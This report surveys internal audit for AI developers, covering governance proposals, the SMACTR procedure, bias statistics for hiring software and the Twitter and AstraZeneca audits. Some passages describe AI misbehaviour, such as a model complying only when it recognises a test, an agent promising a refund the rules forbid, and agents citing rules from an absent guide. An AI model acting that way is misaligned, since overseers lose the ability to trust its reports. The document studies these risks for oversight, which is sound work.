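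Schuett's second argument is that boards need better information. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to reverse the decision. Some directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett concedes that an internal audit function might not have changed anything, but he uses the episode to show how much can depend on whether directors know what managers know.

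Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager wants to release a model despite warning signs could go to someone outside the management chain without sensitive information leaving the company. He acknowledges that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

Schuett accepts that internal audits would create friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have delayed the release by more weeks or months. Schuett thinks a delay could have benefited both the company and the public, since rushed releases are costly too. Alphabet's share price, for example, fell 9% after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. He also concedes that senior managers can gain control of an audit function through informal influence, and that the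 function is only useful if its auditors are able and willing to find problems. Few people know both AI and internal auditing, so he recommends training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing.

Schuett's evidence for his proposal comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors, and fraud is a more familiar problem than an unexpected capability in a new model. The studies make the proposal plausible but do not show how well it would work at an AI developer. The most convincing part of the proposal is the argument about information, which assumes only that executives sometimes have reasons to present their work favourably.

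### Four choices in setting up an audit function

Schuett left open how a developer should set up such a function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address this question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examining what to audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access. Their comparisons are informed judgements based on professional standards and examples from other industries, not measurements at AI companies.

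#### Scope

Auditors can examine models, the systems around them or the way the company makes decisions. In a model audit, they might check whether the developer's tests detect dangerous capabilities and whether its filters block harmful answers. This provides the most direct evidence about the model, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release and becomes outdated quickly as people find new ways around the filters. It also does not show whether someone could steal the model.

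An audit of the systems around a model covers matters such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills it needs, and its findings stay valid for longer than those from an audit of the model itself. It can show whether the company would notice someone misusing the model, but not how dangerous the misuse would be.

Governance audits, which look at who approves releases and how warnings reach the board, are the cheapest and least disruptive. But they can miss bad practice in an organisation whose procedures are good. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it failed to fix known vulnerabilities that attackers then exploited.

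Gomez and colleagues conclude that no single level is sufficient. In their sample plan, auditors spend 100 days on tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 on the filters and 80 on incident response. In a sample finding on incident response, the company deletes records of conversations before investigators can use them, so it cannot establish what caused an incident. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, and the report names the manager responsible for the change.

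#### Staffing

A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees know the organisation, can follow up on old findings and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company. But outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Auditors recruited from a safety team may also check controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing their former work.

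An outside firm can start quickly and has experience of how other companies work. But it may know little about AI, and it has a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting services to the developer. The developer would also have to share sensitive information more widely.

Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists where necessary. The executive would keep control of the audit plan and could limit which outsiders see the most sensitive material. This arrangement requires more coordination and risks leaving it unclear who is responsible for a finding. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then moved to a mixed arrangement, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

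#### Frequency

A company has to decide how often to revise its audit plan as well as how often to audit each area. IIA standards require a fresh risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it quarterly. Gomez and colleagues regard an annual plan with regular updates as the minimum for AI developers, because the risks can change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

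Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think an annual cycle suits governance, which changes slowly. They would reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for fast-changing risks or after a serious incident, since each audit takes staff away from safety and engineering work. If a problem arises suddenly, auditors could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

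Software could check some controls continuously, for example by watching for unauthorised access to a model. That would catch problems early and spare employees repeated requests for evidence. But the software would be expensive to build, would handle a lot of sensitive data, and would itself need auditing.

#### Access

At an AI developer, internal auditors' usual right of access could extend to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

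Gomez and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of information. Organisation charts and board minutes carry little security risk, and auditors cannot plan their work without them. Written procedures and system documentation show how a control should work, but could help an attacker get around it. Interviews and incident records show whether people follow the procedures. Boeing, for example, had documented procedures for its 737 MAX, but operational audits found that workers systematically failed to follow them. Technical material such as weights, logs and test results is the most sensitive, and auditors need it to verify claims about the model itself.

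Developers can reduce the danger by letting auditors work in a secure room or by limiting what they see and for how long. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, temporary and limited access to records of two models' reasoning. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. Otherwise, the board might mistake a review of documents for a test of the controls.

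### What AI developers have in place

In 2024 Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and a company might have had an undisclosed one. Ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, gave a similar picture a year later. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, reproduced the ratings in July 2025. The ratings include these scores, out of 100%.

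| What SaferAI looked for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function involved in AI governance | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| External auditors | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Committee advising management on risk decisions | 10% | 90% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
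| Board committee overseeing risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Anthropic received any credit for internal audit, and it received little. The item covers auditors involved in AI governance, so a company with a conventional financial audit department could still score zero. OpenAI was rated well for its board committee overseeing risk, but received no credit for internal auditors who could tell that committee whether management's reports were reliable.

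The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has no separate indicator for internal audit, but its recommendations suggest that the gap remains. Its expert panel urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and appoint an executive risk officer, and found it unclear which internal body could halt a release against executives' wishes. The panel urged Meta to create a way of auditing its safety framework. It credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, which can complement an internal audit function but do not give the board auditors of its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may prompt further change, since signatories commit to assigning responsibility for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks.

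Developers more often have a review body within management, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Under the company's Responsible AI Standard (2022), product teams must notify the office if customers will put a system to a "sensitive use". The category covers systems that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Software that ranks job applicants would qualify. The office can then set requirements beyond those that apply to every product. This is second-line work, whereas an internal auditor would check, for example, whether product teams report all the cases they should.

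Anthropic has a team that tries to show how the company's methods for keeping its models under control could fail. Schuett thinks it could be an example for internal auditors who want to test whether models deceive their evaluators. However, the team examines only those methods, while an internal audit function examines the company's risk management as a whole.

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, as part of its framework for managing severe risks. The company's leaders can override the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute panel wants OpenAI to remove. Under the framework, the board can overrule the leaders, but it can only do so if the directors learn of the disagreement. An internal audit function could report it to them without going through those leaders.

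## How is an internal audit carried out?

Raji and colleagues proposed SMACTR, a procedure for auditing a product in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is a document that an audit requires or produces, such as an interview transcript or a test report.

Raji and colleagues explain the stages using an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients and has adopted principles on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and another wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

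| Stage | What goes in | What comes out, and who produces it | What the company can then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and ethical principles, from the product team | Ethical review and social impact assessment, by the auditors | Which harms to investigate |
| Mapping | Records of earlier work; access to staff | Stakeholder map, system overview, interview findings and a first list of failures, by the auditors with staff help | Which risks to test first |
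| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets and design documents, from the product and engineering teams | Completed checklist, by the auditors | Whether the records are good enough to proceed |
| Testing | The system and the list of priority risks | Test results and risk chart, by the auditors | Which principles the product puts at risk |
| Reflection | Everything gathered so far | Mitigation plan, by auditors and engineers together; design history file and summary report, by the auditors | Whether to release, change or abandon the product |

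SMACTR begins once a company has chosen a product to audit, and Raji and colleagues do not cover how to make that choice. They accept a lighter version of the procedure when a company needs less assurance.

### Scoping and mapping

During scoping, the auditors read the requirements, confirm which principles apply and look at similar products for signs of possible harm, but they hardly examine the system itself. They then write a social impact assessment, which describes how the product could affect people's health, rights, property or communities, and how severe the harm could be in the setting where it would be used.

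The assessment informs an ethical review, in which a board asks who the product would affect and whether it fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want the board to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. Reviewers can also record a first opinion and then consider whether they might regret it later.

The auditors expect the photo booth to do little worse than annoy or exclude customers, but they have to consider that a bad prediction by the child-abuse tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

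In the mapping stage, the auditors find out how the product came about. They list who worked on it and what each person contributed, so later investigators also know whom to ask. They interview staff because decisions that make sense separately can cause problems together. For example, one engineer may choose a dataset for its size, while another sets a threshold on the assumption that the dataset is representative.

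The auditors begin the FMEA, the list of possible failures and their effects. The smile detector may not work for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual. False alarms from the child-abuse tool could overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

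### Collecting the documents

The auditors next check which of the expected documents exist. If some are missing, they can reconstruct them from interviews or require the product team to write them. They should label reconstructed documents as such, since people who explain a decision a year later may misremember their reasons as better than they were.

The most important documents at this stage are model cards and datasheets. A model card describes what a model is for, how its developers built it, what they assumed and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet records how the data in a dataset were collected, whether they concern people and whether anyone reviewed the collection for ethical problems. The idea comes from electronics, where a datasheet gives a component's operating characteristics and recommended uses.

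In the photo-booth case, the model card warns against treating a smile as proof of a good mood. The datasheet covers CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 face photographs that Company X used to build the detector. Women appear in 58.1% of the photographs, and 77.8% show people aged 45 or under.

Raji and colleagues also report that 14.2% of the faces are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned. They appear to have transposed the figures, because their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 85.8% lighter and 14.2% darker. The proposed remedy is to add photographs of underrepresented groups, so in a real audit, a team using the transposed figures would add lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. Auditors therefore need to check a datasheet against its source, and preferably against the data.

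### Testing and the decision to release

The auditors choose tests based on the failures they ranked highest. For the smile detector, they might use photographs designed to confuse it. For the child-abuse tool, they might create varied family profiles, then change details that correlate with race or poverty and see whether the predictions change. Raji and colleagues call this adversarial testing, because the testers try to make the system fail.

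The auditors enter the results in an ethical risk analysis chart and rate each risk as high, mid or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They take severity from the earlier stages and estimate likelihood from how often a failure occurred in the adversarial tests. That estimate needs care because a detector that fails on half of 40 deliberately difficult photographs would not necessarily fail for half of all customers.

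In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and work out remedies with the engineers. The smile detector performs worse for some underrepresented groups, so the team could retrain it on more varied faces. Raji and colleagues also suggest that the booth ask permission on screen, leave the automatic trigger off by default and explain how the company stores photographs. Company X could approve the product once the team had made these changes.

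The child-abuse tool might stall at this point, or Company X might cancel it. The company would have to look further into the ethics of the use and ask whether the team could carry out the necessary safeguards. A photo-booth customer can decline the automatic trigger and loses only a picture if it fails, but a family under investigation has no such choice. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more endangered children but also bring more families under wrongful suspicion, so engineers cannot remove both harms by adjusting it.

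People who screen cases without the tool make mistakes too, so cancelling it is not automatically the safe choice. For a decision this serious, auditors should also compare the tool's errors with those of the existing procedure.

The auditors then collect the documents in an algorithmic design history file and condense them into a summary report for the company's leaders.

### Scoring a possible failure

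The following example is invented. A company uses software to score CVs and passes the highest-scoring applicants to its recruiters. During mapping, auditors notice that the software may treat a career break as a lack of experience.

In a common form of FMEA, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the three scores. A high detection score means people are unlikely to notice the failure. The auditors give this failure 8 for severity, because an applicant could miss out on a job, and 5 for occurrence, because career breaks are fairly common. They give it 7 for detection, because recruiters never see the rejected CVs. The product is 8 × 5 × 7 = 280.

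The engineers change how the software calculates experience, and recruiters start to review a random sample of rejected CVs each week. After new tests, the auditors lower the occurrence score to 2 and the detection score to 3. Severity stays at 8 because a wrongly rejected applicant still loses as much. The new product is 8 × 2 × 3 = 48.

Multiplying the three numbers can make a risk look smaller than it is. If the company had introduced the weekly review without changing the software, the score would have fallen to 8 × 5 × 3 = 120, although the software would have made just as many mistakes. Multiplying can also give very different failures the same score. A leak of applicants' medical details might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, the same as a trivial formatting error in nearly every CV (2 × 10 × 2).

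Multiplying the scores is unsound because they only rank failures. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is five times as bad. Auditors can partly correct for this by examining every failure of very high severity, whatever the product of its scores.

Raji and colleagues rank risks only by likelihood and severity, so a risk does not rank lower just because it is easy to detect. However, this also means that a hidden failure can rank no higher than an obvious one. In the CV example, the auditors would need to record separately that recruiters never see the rejected applicants.

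### Comparing selection rates

The same auditors want to know whether the software selects men and women at similar rates. They calculate an impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. New York City's bias-audit law also uses such ratios. Here are two invented samples:

| Sample | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 | 3.4 |
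| Small | 30 of 100 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.67 | 1.2 |

The z value compares the gap with the variation that chance would normally produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. In the large sample, p is 384/1,400, or about 0.274. Dividing the gap of 0.09 by 0.0264 gives a z of about 3.4. If the software selected men and women at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if z exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to one sample in 20.

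Both ratios fall below the 80% mark of the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, such a result is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower rate of selection for a race, sex or ethnic group (EEOC, 2024). In the questions and answers accompanying the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies described the rule as a "rule of thumb" for finding serious discrepancies. A failure doesn't by itself prove unlawful discrimination, and an employer that passes may still have discriminated.

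The small sample shows a slightly worse ratio than the large one but provides much weaker evidence. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 23% of the time. The data are compatible with a true gap of about 25 percentage points against women, or about 5 points in their favour. If the company had selected three more women and three fewer men, women would have had the higher rate.

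A z of 1.2 does not show that the software is fair, either. If it selected 30% of men and 20% of women, an auditor who repeatedly drew samples of this size would get a significant result only about one time in five. The EEOC gave this weakness of significance tests as its reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule. But *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculates that, with small numbers, the rule can also miss real differences and can often raise false alarms.

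The rule can also miss a difference in a large sample. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94, so the employer passes. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat that as adverse impact.

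Auditors with too few applicants can wait for more data, as the EEOC suggests. Internal auditors can also run the software on thousands of old CVs, or on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Swapping names isolates the effect of the name, but it would not reveal whether the software penalises career breaks, which may be more common among women.

Auditors should also look beyond the comparisons that the guidelines require. The guidelines ask employers to compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with each other, but generally don't ask them to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. *Gender Shades* found its largest errors in such a subgroup. The agencies also normally start with the whole hiring process, so a fair interview stage could offset an unfair CV screen and hide it from them.

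### Setting the pass mark

The company has to decide how large a gap it will accept, since this cannot be calculated. A stricter limit gives more protection to applicants whom the software might treat unfairly, but leads to more investigations of harmless differences. Raji and colleagues suggest that ethics may need something like the tolerable-risk thresholds used in safety engineering, but they do not propose a figure.

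The company should set the pass mark before the tests begin. A team that already knows its ratio is 0.70 may find reasons to accept 0.65, or to count only the months in which the ratio was higher. The company should also decide in advance which groups to compare, how many applicants the tests need to include and what happens if the result is inconclusive. Senior managers should approve these choices, because they determine how much unfairness the company will tolerate and in whose interest.

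If the software fails, auditors next check whether its scores predict job performance. The federal guidelines require evidence of this from an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact. If two procedures predict about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. So auditors should test alternatives, such as a version of the software that ignores career breaks.

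American employers may soon have to justify their own pass marks for audits. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the rule, but employers remain liable for disparate impact under federal law. The National Law Review had earlier reported that the agency expected a rescission to take effect in January 2027 and did not intend it to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers can still use the 80% figure as a warning sign, but they can no longer count on the EEOC to accept it as a standard.

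### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose the software rejects an applicant in March and she complains in September. By then the company has updated the software twice, so running her CV again may produce a different score. To find out what happened, an auditor needs the CV as the software read it, the versions of the model and the surrounding code, the job criteria and cut-off score used that day, and a log of the result. The log should also show whether a recruiter saw the application and what they did.

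Those records explain the rejection, but to find out whether the company should have been using that version, the auditor also needs its training data record, its test results, and a record of who approved it and what risks they accepted. Traceability depends on version numbers and dates as much as on the documents themselves, because a test report is of little use if nobody can tell which model it describes.

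A company has to decide how much of this material to keep. The federal guidelines let employers with many applicants keep impact data for a sample of them. A suitable sample is enough to calculate selection rates, but not to answer an applicant outside it. Keeping every CV creates a privacy risk, so the company needs strict limits on who can see the CVs and a retention period long enough to cover complaints.

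Auditors also have to ask whether anyone could have changed the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence about AI agents from 0 to 3 on this point. An agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs that the agent cannot alter but its provider can get 1. Records that nobody can alter unnoticed once stored get 2, and records protected against fabrication from the start get 3.

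An authentic record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification tools that checked 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have captured only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. A digital signature on such a record would prove that nobody had tampered with it, but the record would still cover only the beginning of the page.

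Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. In the CV example, a secure log of every score could omit applicants whose files the software failed to open, and those applicants may have the strongest complaint.

### General-purpose models and agents

The CV software has one purpose, so a team can describe its intended use in a page. A general-purpose language model can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, so its developer cannot list every use during scoping. The developer can audit the model's dangerous capabilities and general safeguards, and leave each company that builds a product on the model to audit its own use. Neither audit can replace the other. If a hospital uses the model, for example, the developer does not know the patients, and only the developer can inspect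 how the model was trained.

Agents are also harder to audit because they act. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a system as more agentic the less precisely people specify its goal, the more directly it affects the world, and the more it pursues goals and plans ahead. Software that scores applications for a human to decide on ranks low on all of these, and Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional model audit is enough for such software. An agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and raises exceptions without approval ranks high.

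Auditing such an agent means examining what it did at each step. Many existing methods check whether an agent used the right tools in the right order with the right settings. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that these checks do not show whether the agent applied the right policy or told the user the truth. For example, an AI travel agent might cancel the correct booking with the correct command and then promise a refund that the company's rules don't allow.

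The paper proposes a fuller record that separates three types of action. When an agent reads information, auditors check privacy and authorisation. When it changes something, they check whether the change followed policy and whether anyone can reverse it. When it communicates, they check whether what it had seen supports its statements.

#### Frequent updates

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models appear roughly every 110 days, and note that auditing each version before release may be infeasible. A company that builds on someone else's model can also find that its product behaves differently after the developer updates the model.

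A full SMACTR audit for every update would be impractical. A company could instead decide beforehand which changes require repeating which stages. A new model version might require repeating only the tests for the most serious risks. If the system gains a new ability, such as permission to make payments, the auditors should return to scoping because the ability creates harms that the original assessment did not consider.

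Between audits, software can check for violations of rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which happens continuously while a system runs, from auditing, which is mainly a formal examination of its past behaviour. The paper's algorithms can do both by checking sequences of inputs and outputs against rules, without access to the model's internals. One version can also predict a violation and intervene. A rule for the invoice agent might be that no payment may occur before an approval. Such software finds only violations of rules that someone has written, so auditors still need to look for harms that no rule covers.

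#### Behaviour that depends on the test

A model may behave well during a test because it recognises the test, as Schuett warned. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the auditors' tasks. In 500 test tasks, the auditors would find about 5 violations instead of 25, and would estimate the rate at 1%. With 5,000 tasks of the same kind, they would still estimate about 1% and be more confident in that estimate.

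More realistic tests help, as do samples of the model's behaviour in actual use. Test conditions can matter even when a model doesn't tend to recognise tests. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) studies agents that train with a written guide and then work without it. Some still cite rules from the missing guide, such as a "Destination First Policy". These citations would look reasonable to an auditor who tested the agents with the guide present, so the researchers also audited them without it.

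Internal auditors have an advantage because they can compare a system's statements with its logs and code. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) does this for Lita, an AI companion with a memory, by comparing Lita's descriptions of itself with users' judgements of those descriptions and with records of which mechanisms ran. This can reveal claims that users believed although the mechanism behind them had not run, as well as claims that cannot be confirmed or refuted because the logs record too little.

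### Audits partly done by other models

Agents can produce far more records than people can read, so auditors increasingly use other models to examine them. In the study of agents and missing guides, a Kimi model labelled the records, and humans reviewed a sample of those it flagged. For some of the agents, a different model also audited 1,245 records that Kimi had cleared, containing 21,419 steps, and humans settled each disagreement between the two models. This design checks for both false alarms and missed faults, but humans won't see a fault that both models miss.

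How often that happens depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if a system and its auditor each miss a share p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is p² + ρp(1 − p). If each misses 20%, then 4% of faults escape both when the misses are independent, and 12% escape when the correlation is 0.5. If the two always miss the same faults, 20% escape, and the auditor catches nothing that the system missed.

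Adding similar auditors helps less than their number suggests. In the same analysis, n auditors with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8, and adding more never raises the figure above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes. Choosing a model from another family is therefore a sensible start but does not guarantee independence. Human reviewers share none of the models' components, though they may still find the same cases difficult.

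Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would surface only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They did not measure this figure but derived it from assumptions, including that 90% of failures are common to the agent and an auditor from the same model family, and that an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. The calculation shows how quickly several weaknesses can compound, but it does not estimate how any real audit team performs.

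An auditing model can also change from one audit to the next. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners tried a system in which one agent invented attacks on a model and another judged whether the attacks had worked. They wanted to know whether the attacks were up to date, whether they were becoming repetitive and how reliable the judge was. The paper recommends recording the versions of the auditing agents and their prompts, and evaluating the agents and prompts periodically. Otherwise, a company that finds fewer failures than in its last audit may not know whether its product improved or its auditing agents got worse.

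Auditors can test whether the auditing model still catches faults by planting known ones in the records and counting how many it finds. If it catches 45 of 50 planted faults in March and 30 of 50 in June, a fall in reported failures over that period does not show that the audited system has improved. The count covers only the kinds of fault that the auditors thought to plant, so people still need to read some of the records that every model has cleared.

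## What have internal audits found, and what changed afterwards?

Organisations publish few of their internal audits, and they choose which ones. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people involved in AI ethics audits in seven countries, found that the audits tended to lack external reporting. Published cases can therefore show what an audit can find and how a company responded, but not how often audits find problems or managers ignore them. Companies may hold back embarrassing results, though Twitter published its best-known audit because the company had already been embarrassed.

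### Twitter's image-cropping model

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photographs for previews with a model that predicted where people would look first. The model scored each part of a picture, and the software generally centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted pictures in which the preview showed a white face and cut out a Black one. Others complained that previews showed women's bodies instead of their heads.

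Before releasing the model, Twitter tested it by joining two faces into one image and recording which face the model scored higher. Staff repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that the tests showed no racial or gender bias. But 200 trials can easily miss a modest bias. If a model favours white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size will give a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

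After the complaints, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran a larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. All three worked at Twitter, two of them in an ethics team that the company later disbanded. They took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and ran 10,000 random pairings for each pair of groups. An unbiased model would have favoured each group in half of the pairings.

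| Groups compared | Share of pairings in which the model favoured the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 64% |

The margin of error for each pair of subgroups is about one percentage point, but it accounts only for random variation in how the photographs were paired. The smallest group had 213 photographs, so a different set of celebrities could have changed the results by more than one point.

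The racial gap also depended on how the auditors presented the photographs. When Yee and colleagues scored each one separately and then compared the scores, women still tended to score higher than men, but Black men now tended to score higher than white men. They suggest that lighter skin may have stood out against the dark backgrounds common in the set, and call this explanation speculative.

To check the complaint that crops focused on women's bodies, the auditors examined 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. The crop missed the head in at most three photographs from each group, and in those cases it usually focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley (2021), in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, tested the same model from outside on 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, with company logos behind them. They judged that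 138 of the crops, or 41%, focused on the woman's body in the way users had described.

Both audits found that the problem arose because text and logos drew the model's attention away from faces, but they tested different photographs. The outside auditors started from pictures that users had complained about and looked for more like them, so their 41% does not estimate how often the problem occurred across Twitter. It does show that the company's sample contained too few of the pictures on which the model failed.

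Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using the model for cropping. They argued that treating groups equally would not solve the problem, because users would still have no say in how the preview presented them. They also pointed out that the software always chose the part of a picture that scored highest, however small its lead. If two faces in a popular picture scored almost the same, everyone who posted it would still get a preview of the same face.

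Twitter did largely stop cropping photographs automatically. In March 2021 it began testing the display of standard-proportion photographs in full on its iPhone and Android apps, and by 19 May it had extended this to all users of those apps, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). However, public complaints had already led the company to announce in October 2020 that it was working to rely less on automatic cropping. The audit gave Twitter better evidence for the change, but it is hard to say how much the audit contributed to it.

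### Twitter's experiment on political content

In its other well-known audit, Twitter tested whether its ranking of posts favoured one side of politics. When the company introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. By 2020 this control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The audit depended on inside access, because outsiders could not have created such a group.

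Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared the control group with a sample of users who had personalised feeds. They counted how many people in each group saw posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. They defined amplification as:

amplification = (share of the personalised group reached ÷ share of the control group reached) − 1

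A value of 0% means ranking made no difference, and 100% means it doubled a party's reach. In Canada the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party had a statistically significant advantage over the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries, all but Germany. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

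When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user once. If ranking brings two politicians from the same party 100 extra readers each, the party gains 200 readers if they are all different people, but only 100 if both politicians gain the same readers. A company could therefore make its system look biased or neutral by choosing which of the two measures to report.

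The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking. People in the control group still saw posts that others had found through personalised feeds and shared, which made the two groups more alike. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the system being tested kept changing.

The audit measured a difference without explaining it. The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) offers a possible explanation. Twitter ranked posts partly by how likely users were to engage with them, and outside researchers found that conservative politicians more often attracted large numbers of critical replies. If that explanation is right, a change that reduced the gap might also have hidden posts that people wanted to argue with. SlashGear quotes Twitter as saying that it needed "further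 root cause analysis" before deciding what to change, if anything. This audit concerned the ranking system at the centre of Twitter's product, whereas the cropping audit had an obvious remedy that required the company to give up little.

### AstraZeneca's audit of its own procedures

The drug company AstraZeneca published five ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020 and commissioned an audit against them a year later. Its internal audit function coordinated the work, and an outside professional services firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi followed the process for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024). The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research.

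The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI and looked more closely at selected projects, through interviews and documents. They did not test models or inspect code or datasets. Even so, the audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting the company's AI governance into practice.

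One difficulty was deciding which systems the principles covered. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians objected to new paperwork for methods they had used for years. AstraZeneca settled on a list of examples. The rules excluded a routine statistical test in data analysis but covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial.

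This was practical, but it left the company without a complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for closer review. That is a serious weakness in an audit, because a manager who wants to avoid scrutiny can put forward a well-run project. SR 11-7 called for banks' internal auditors to check for such gaps in the inventory.

Another gap concerned systems bought from other companies. When the auditors asked how a supplier had collected its training data, one employee replied, "We don't have access to that data." Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies strict rules only to systems it builds itself, its riskier projects may move to suppliers. They recommend adding ethical criteria to existing purchasing procedures.

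The clearest effect came before the auditors reported anything, when managers who knew an audit was coming discussed the principles with their teams and set up procedures to show that they were following them. Some interviewees worried that staff were preparing for the audit rather than for the problems it was meant to address. Staff in parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document during the audit.

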